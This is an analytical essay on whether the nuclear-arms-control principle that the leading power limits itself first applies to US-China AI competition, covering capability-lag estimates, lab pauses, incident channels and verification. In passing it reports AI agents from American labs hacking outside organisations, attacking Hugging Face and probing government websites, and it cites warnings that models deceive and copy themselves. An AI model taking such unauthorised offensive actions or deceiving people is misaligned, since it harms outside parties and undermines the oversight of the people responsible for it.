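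Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested to the newspaper that people in American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" because progress there is faster and closer to the frontier. Her point could support an argument for the leader acting first that doesn't depend on fairness or security, though she did not make that argument herself. The company with the most capable models meets new dangers first, so it has the first chance to respond to them. If Qian is right about why American laboratories may see more dangers, American companies could persuade Chinese ones more effectively by sharing evidence of what went wrong than by describing China as a threat.

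### China's own warnings

Chinese regulators published the 2026 edition of the country's AI safety governance framework on the same day that the Foreign Ministry complained of fearmongering. The framework says AI is showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", which was the first of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. It warns that the speed and direction of the technology might exceed human anticipation and control, and that this "demands attention and vigilance". The Straits Times reports that China's standards agency issued the document under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator.

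The 2025 edition warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself, acquire outside resources and compete with humanity for control. The new edition adds that models are increasingly capable of deception. These warnings are as serious as many from American executives, but attention and vigilance fall far short of a limit on how fast AI is developed.

Xi Jinping had taken a similar position in July. "We should ensure that AI is always under human control," he said, before urging countries to oppose "overstretching" national security in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. *The Wall Street Journal* read the second remark as criticism of American chip controls. Beijing can regard AI as dangerous and the controls as unfair without contradicting itself. In an article on 13 September, its state security minister, Chen Yixin, described AI's threats to Communist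 Party rule, infrastructure and the military, and stressed the danger of foreign adversaries exploiting it.

The same gap between warning and practice exists inside Chinese companies. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, told employees in July that the company would work for the next two years on systems that can improve themselves. He also promised to spend heavily on safety, including billions of dollars on understanding how models reach their decisions. Anthropic's release of Mythos, a system that finds security flaws automatically, alarmed Beijing, which pushed Chinese companies to match it. Z.AI said in August that it had done so.

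### Washington's refusal and the laboratories' pauses

The American government rejected a slowdown before and after Amodei's essay. Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Trump told reporters on 13 September that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because whoever wins the AI race "wins". The next day he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

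Bessent and the Chinese engineers both opposed slowing down, but for opposite reasons. Bessent feared that the United States would lose its lead, while the engineers wanted China to catch up. Bessent's position leaves more room for an agreement, at least in principle, because Chinese restraint would remove his stated objection. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, raises this possibility but concedes that Chinese cooperation might not change the American calculation.

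Some companies had already paused work on their own. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI then imposed a two-week pause on training meant to prepare its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Both resumed most of the paused work after strengthening their safeguards. In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported.

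These pauses show that a leading laboratory can stop for safety reasons without waiting for a competitor or a treaty, but not that it can sustain a long pause. Each company was fixing a particular failure and meant to resume, and neither offered its pause to China as a first step for others to match. A few weeks was also too short to tell whether Chinese companies would have slowed down in response or used the time to catch up.

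In an open letter that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked more broadly for Washington to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not specify a method.

Despite its rhetoric, the Trump administration had meanwhile been holding back American models. The Center for American Progress describes a secret licensing system, voluntary in name, that developed over the summer. Officials used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. They exempted Chinese models that anyone can download. Within the United States, the leader's companies therefore faced tighter restrictions than their Chinese competitors. However, the restrictions applied to releasing models, and a company can keep developing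 a model it is not allowed to sell.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Before Xi's visit to the White House in late September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two governments would notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent said he wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", as Lonergan (2026) reports in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

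After the two presidents met, each government published its own account. China's said the countries could continue their dialogue on AI, exchange views on its risks and benefits, and jointly prevent its misuse. It also affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", which extends the 2024 agreement about nuclear launch decisions to AI as a whole, but only as a principle. The American account was more specific, announcing a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November 2026.

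Lonergan calls these confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. They include no way to verify or enforce compliance, they would not restrain either country's AI development, and in her view they are not arms control. They most resemble China's missile launch notices, which it gives when it chooses but will not make binding. An incident channel would be useful if an American or Chinese model attacked computers in the other country, because officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack, although the other side could not use the channel to confirm that this was true.

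Before the summit, analysts at the Center for American Progress had recommended an "AI red phone" and a dated series of meetings, and the two presidents roughly agreed to both. The analysts had also wanted the governments to define a genuine security threat that would justify slowing development, but no such definition appears in the terms that Lonergan quotes. On 6 November she still described the next exchange as upcoming, and it is unclear whether it took place by the end of the month. Amodei applauded the channel in his November essay.

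### Who says that the leader must go first

The nearest Chinese equivalent of the leader-first argument appeared before Amodei's essay, in a post that the state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), published around the start of September. It set out two principles for AI talks with Washington. The first was to separate genuine security threats from "what is merely technological competition". The second was that Washington had to show that any rules were "equally effective against its own companies" before discussing them with China. CCTV also asked whether Washington should investigate firms such as Anthropic and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models.

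As in the nuclear argument, the United States would go first, but the demand is smaller. CCTV wanted Washington to regulate American companies. It did not say that they must slow down until China has caught up, or that a country with less capable models may refuse limits until then. The Center for American Progress notes that observers widely took the post as a signal of Beijing's terms, but warns against reading too much into it.

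The think tank considers the second principle mostly met already. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. That assessment is generous, because the audits are more than a year away and Washington can't prove anything to Beijing with a licensing system it keeps secret.

In the public exchange of September, the comparison with nuclear weapons came mainly from outside the Chinese government. *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporters likened advanced AI to a nuclear weapon that China did not think it had built yet. In a letter to *The Straits Times*, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the policy adviser Falcucci wrote that Amodei had mentioned the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between Washington and Moscow. Falcucci thought it unrealistic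 to expect China to negotiate after calling it a "grave danger", and suggested starting from the vulnerability that both countries share.

At Davos in January, Amodei had also likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. That is an argument for denying a country a weapon, whereas the talks with Moscow were about how many weapons two nuclear-armed governments would each keep. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and China's nuclear buildup suggests one possible answer.

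Amodei's November proposals would partly meet CCTV's second principle. He called for American legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pacing of frontier AI. If Congress passed it, American companies would be under public rules before Washington asked Beijing to accept any. But Johnson had said in September that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety, and the export controls Xi had objected to would stay in place.

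## Whether the leader-first argument carries over to AI

No Chinese official has applied the whole nuclear argument to AI, but one easily could, arguing that American companies built the most capable models and created most of the danger, so fairness requires them to slow down first. The official could add that a country makes itself less safe if it accepts limits while its rival stays far ahead, so the rival must first give up much of its lead. The nuclear versions of these claims depend on facts that negotiators can roughly establish, such as how many warheads each state has and how many it needs to retaliate, but nobody has yet established the equivalent facts for AI.

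### How far ahead the United States is

AI has no natural unit like the warhead. Analysts compare computing power, scores on standard tests (benchmarks), or the number of months by which China's best models trail America's (the capability lag).

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), estimates the lag with a method borrowed from school testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

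1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

so it succeeds half the time when its ability equals the difficulty. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and compares the models' abilities. In spring 2026 it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, about equal to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

How far Chinese models appear to trail American ones depends on which benchmarks are used. On those DeepSeek reported, its V4 Pro looked as good as American models only two months old. On CAISI's private software test it scored 44 per cent, against 78 per cent for GPT-5.5, but on one public mathematics test it scored 97 per cent against 100. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on another Chinese model, explains that many AI companies buy training data for the benchmarks they are behind on. Private tests are therefore a better guide, but CAISI is part of the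 US government, one of the two competitors. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's data show a widening gap, while an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one.

Most estimates given in months put the lag between four and nine. The research group Epoch AI has compared the two countries' models since 2023. DeepSeek estimated its own lag in a technical paper quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports the view of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. The British figure, from NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, covers only open-weight models, which anyone can download. The latest estimate, in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, takes account of tighter American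 rules on renting chips and new defences against distillation.

| Date | Estimate by | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | 3 to 6 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | 8 months |
| June 2026 | Sacks | 6 to 9 months |
| July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | may grow to 9 months |

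The gap looks smaller in percentage terms. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 per cent on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 9 per cent in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Caixin Global (2026) had reported near parity on benchmarks in April, based on Stanford's AI Index. But a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability if the tasks are too easy to separate the best models. By late November the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model scored 47. On an earlier version of the index, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had trailed by only three points, 60 to 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, so the models' progress explains only part of the increase in the gap.

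The gap also varies by skill. Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard within hours of its release in July, but it trailed the best American models in hacking tests, which matter more for an argument about security. When British and American government testers asked it that month to break into a simulated company network, it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In another test, the best American models took full control of the target software in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

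The gap in computing power is much larger. Before the Beijing summit in May, McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China would produce only about 2 per cent as much computing power in 2026 as American firms have. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that America had ten times as much total computing power as China, which gave it a lead of one to two years. China's measured lag is shorter, probably because Chinese companies also buy, rent and smuggle American chips and learn from American models.

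The United States leads on all these measures, whereas in nuclear weapons it trails China in ICBM launchers. The size of its AI lead is much less certain. To "come down to China's level" in AI, as Fu Cong demanded for warheads in 2020, American companies would have to stand still for about seven months, by Epoch AI's average. If the measure were computing power, the United States would have to give up about 98 per cent of its total, on McGuire's figures.

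### Danger from a country that is behind

The fairness argument depends on the leader causing most of the danger, which is roughly true of nuclear weapons. In AI, a company that is months behind can still do great harm. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. Moonshot, its Chinese developer, planned to let anyone download it within days of the test, including criminal groups that can't get hold of any of China's 620 warheads.

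China is not clearly a minor power in AI. Sun (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that the two countries' capabilities give them responsibilities and that they should lead by example. In nuclear diplomacy, Beijing assigns the "special and primary" responsibility to Washington and Moscow. If capability creates responsibility in AI, China bears it as one of the two leaders, and every other country could ask both to go first.

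### Pausing and resuming

Pausing AI training is easier to reverse than dismantling warheads. The United States needs factories, material and time to replace a dismantled warhead, while a company that pauses a training run keeps its chips, data and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both resumed most of their paused work within weeks in 2026. Beijing would therefore have good reason to value an American pause less than an American warhead cut, although some nuclear restraint, such as keeping warheads in storage, is also easy to reverse.

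A pause, though, would permanently shrink the leader's lead. If American companies stop for three months while Chinese ones continue, and both then run at the same speed, the Americans do not get those three months back. Washington would be accepting that loss in return for a promise of restraint, while Beijing would be getting a pause that could end the next day. A limit on building large data centres might suit both sides better, because a company that broke it would need time to build and equip the site.

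### Whether a follower can have enough

Deterrence requires a second-strike capability but not parity in warheads, so a smaller nuclear power can in principle have enough warheads and accept having fewer than its rival. People disagree about whether there is a comparable point at which a country has enough AI capability. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, notes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that some people see AI as a normal technology that will take decades to spread, while others expect a superintelligence explosion within a few years.

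If AI is a normal technology, China loses some money and some military advantage by being seven months behind, but it could accept limits without risking its survival. If a short lead can suddenly become decisive, no lag is safe, and China could not accept limits until it had caught up completely. So in the first case the security argument is too weak to justify refusing limits, and in the second it implies that no partial American slowdown would be enough for China to accept them.

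The same uncertainty affects the leader. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better. She argues that each new Chinese strength becomes another reason to put off slowing down, even when it matters little. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it is short of advanced chips, so the extra electricity adds little computing power. If American officials never decide how large a lead is enough, pacing will never seem safe to them.

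*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposed AI version of nuclear deterrence in which states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate AI. A follower would then need only the means to disrupt the leader's project, rather than parity. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage would have to come before the rival succeeded, based on a judgement about what its computers were about to achieve. A mistaken judgement could start the conflict that the sabotage was supposed to prevent.

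### Companies, chips and inspectors

Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies build frontier AI, and China would have far more companies to control than the United States would. According to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), the United States has three frontier companies, while China has dozens of strong ones that take turns near the top. If one American company slows down alone, another may take the lead, leaving the country as far ahead as before. A leader-first condition would therefore have to bind all the leading American companies, presumably by law, before China could treat it as met.

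Private ownership has some advantages. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that commercial standards and testing practices are already partly public, so an agreement can refer to them more easily than to secret weapons programmes.

Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on missiles. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, cite the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can similarly show that a model is harmless. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, by Dodge and Hochberg (2026), adds that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with no change for an inspector to find. Dodge and Hochberg say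 that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote that part of their article.

McGuire also considers an agreement with China impossible to verify. Yet he, Dodge and Hochberg all want stricter export controls, which require officials to know where advanced chips go. If officials can trace chips well enough to enforce these controls, inspectors could probably count the chips in large data centres too. They would still need access to Chinese sites, because satellites can find data centres, as they can China's desert silos, but can't see inside. Inspectors also could not easily tell what the chips were doing.

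### Accidents that would harm the leader anyway

American warhead cuts reduce the danger to Americans mainly by changing what Russia and China do, but slower AI development could protect Americans even if China changed nothing. Sullivan notes that arms control has dealt chiefly with states threatening each other, while AI may also threaten people by pursuing aims its makers did not intend. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without the involvement of any foreign rival.

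The leader therefore has a reason to slow down first that does not depend on fairness or a Chinese promise. It should do so if slowing down lowers the risk of an accident at home by more than it raises the risk from Chinese companies reaching a dangerous capability first. While the American lead lasts, the added risk from China is fairly small, because American companies would still get there first and could warn others. Once the lead is gone, Chinese companies may meet new dangers first, perhaps with weaker precautions.

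### Years in one field, months in the other

The table shows how long China would need to grow its arsenal from 620 warheads to each of three American totals, both at its fastest recent pace of about 100 a year and at the 20 a year estimated for 2025.

| American total | At 100 a year | At 20 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3,700, the present stockpile | 31 years | 154 years |
| 1,770, the warheads now deployed | 12 years | 58 years |
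| 1,700, the stockpile after a cut of 2,000 | 11 years | 54 years |

If Washington gave up 2,000 warheads, the number Trump mentioned in Shenzhen, and China then broke the deal by building 100 a year, China would still take about 11 years to match the US arsenal. Washington would therefore have time to notice and respond.

In AI the leader would have much less time. Let L be the lead in months, and let the leader slow to a fraction r of the follower's speed. In t months the follower makes t months of progress and the leader makes rt, so the remaining lead is

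L − (1 − r)t

and it disappears after L / (1 − r) months. The table gives the results for three starting leads.

| Lead at the start | Leader at three-quarters speed | Leader at half speed | Leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 16 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 9 months | 36 months | 18 months | 9 months |

With a six-month lead, American companies could run at half speed for a year before China caught up. They would make six months of progress in that year, delaying dangerous capabilities by six months. However much they slowed down, the longest delay possible before China caught up would equal their initial lead, which is the limit Dario Amodei set on pacing by democracies.

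The result changes if an American slowdown also slows the Chinese companies that learn from American models. If the follower drops to a fraction f of its former speed, the lead after t months is

L − (f − r)t

A six-month American lead would last 12 months if the United States halved its pace of AI development and Chinese companies kept theirs. If Chinese companies slowed to three-quarters of their pace because they had less American work to copy, the lead would last 24 months, and the United States could delay dangerous capabilities by a year. If they slowed as much as the Americans, the lead would never disappear. The same dependence would limit what the United States could gain by speeding up, because its faster progress would give Chinese companies more to copy.

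Nobody has measured f. Tom's Hardware expects the lag to grow as Chinese companies lose access to both rented chips and distillation, but the two restrictions took effect together, so it is hard to tell how much each adds to the lag. f could also change, since Chinese companies may get better at original research as they approach the frontier.

American companies could test the leader-first argument by running at half speed for four months and watching whether Chinese companies slowed too. If they did not, the Americans would have lost only two months of lead. The result would be hard to interpret, because estimates of the lag already differ by more than two months and outside testers mostly see models only when companies release them. In the nuclear case, satellite images can show China digging silos for years before it fills them.

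### Lessons drawn from the nuclear record

The most direct lesson is that followers refuse limits until they catch up. McGuire thinks China is extremely unlikely to accept any real limit on catching up while it believes it can. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) describes an older example that supports him. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, proposed that a UN authority take over its weapons and that no country build its own. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and had its own bomb three years later.

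Followers have accepted other kinds of limits, however. Kissinger and Allison note that Washington and Moscow banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere while each was still seeking superiority, and China later signed the 1996 test ban. A rule against releasing models that help people make biological weapons would also treat leader and follower equally, and McGuire agrees that both countries have an interest in preventing such releases. Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the cyber risk, without waiting for an agreement with American companies. One company's delay of one release is weak evidence of whether China would limit development, but it does suggest that the lesson applies more to limits on catching up than to limits on particular dangers.

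China has also discussed nuclear risks for years while refusing to discuss numbers, which suggests starting AI diplomacy with risk reduction. Fujimoto and Benz doubt that the time for AI arms control has come and recommend confidence-building measures first. Sun also proposes starting with shared risks, such as loss of control, because transparency and verification remain difficult. The best objection is that such talks are slow. Sullivan recalls that Washington and Beijing needed more than a year to agree on one sentence about human control of nuclear weapons. At that rate, by the time negotiators finished, China's best models would have caught up with the American models that existed when the talks began.

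Perry World House answers that armed forces take years to absorb a new technology, so agreements reached now would still matter. This argument is persuasive for military uses of AI, but much less so for an accident during training, which could happen before any army adopts the model.

In an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Washington-area think tank, Dodge and Hochberg argue that China favours AI agreements because it intends to cheat while American companies obey the law, and because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, the Soviet record on arms control and China's conduct under trade agreements.

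Dodge and Hochberg's theory fits China's nuclear diplomacy poorly. A government that joined treaties in order to cheat would have had reason to join New START, but China stayed out. It did not seize on Amodei's proposed slowdown either. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that New START's inspections made cheating difficult and that AI has no such inspections. The lack of inspections is a good reason to avoid limits that nobody can check, but a weak reason to reject measures that would be useful even if China cheated, such as audits of American companies.

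McGuire also thinks China lacks the experience that taught the superpowers restraint. Washington and Moscow signed the Hotline Agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and he says their earlier talks had produced nothing of substance. To avoid waiting for an AI disaster, he would tighten export controls until the American lead reached 18 or 24 months, in the hope that fear of American AI would make Beijing negotiate seriously.

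The nuclear record gives little support to that plan. China refused to negotiate in 2020 even though the American arsenal was far larger, and it built more weapons instead. McGuire's best defence is that China could make its own missiles and warheads but still depends on American computing power. That dependence might make it harder for China to catch up by building more, but it would not necessarily make Beijing more willing to talk. A smaller shock may also be enough to start cooperation. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, although nobody has shown that the attack was the reason.

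Talks on AI can also help nuclear diplomacy. Perry World House doubts that three nuclear powers can revive Cold War treaties, but it sees more chance of agreement on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons, because governments are worried about both. The best precedent is the 2024 statement on human control, and the dialogue promised in Shenzhen would be an obvious place to continue. Sun suggests asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, then going through each step of a nuclear decision to find where AI would be most dangerous.

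McGuire doubts that this can go much further, because he thinks nuclear launch may be the only military decision both governments would willingly keep AI out of. Sun himself considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. The two governments could still agree that a person must check any AI warning of an attack before it reaches a national leader. This would not require them to reveal how many warheads they have, but neither could easily check that the other was complying.
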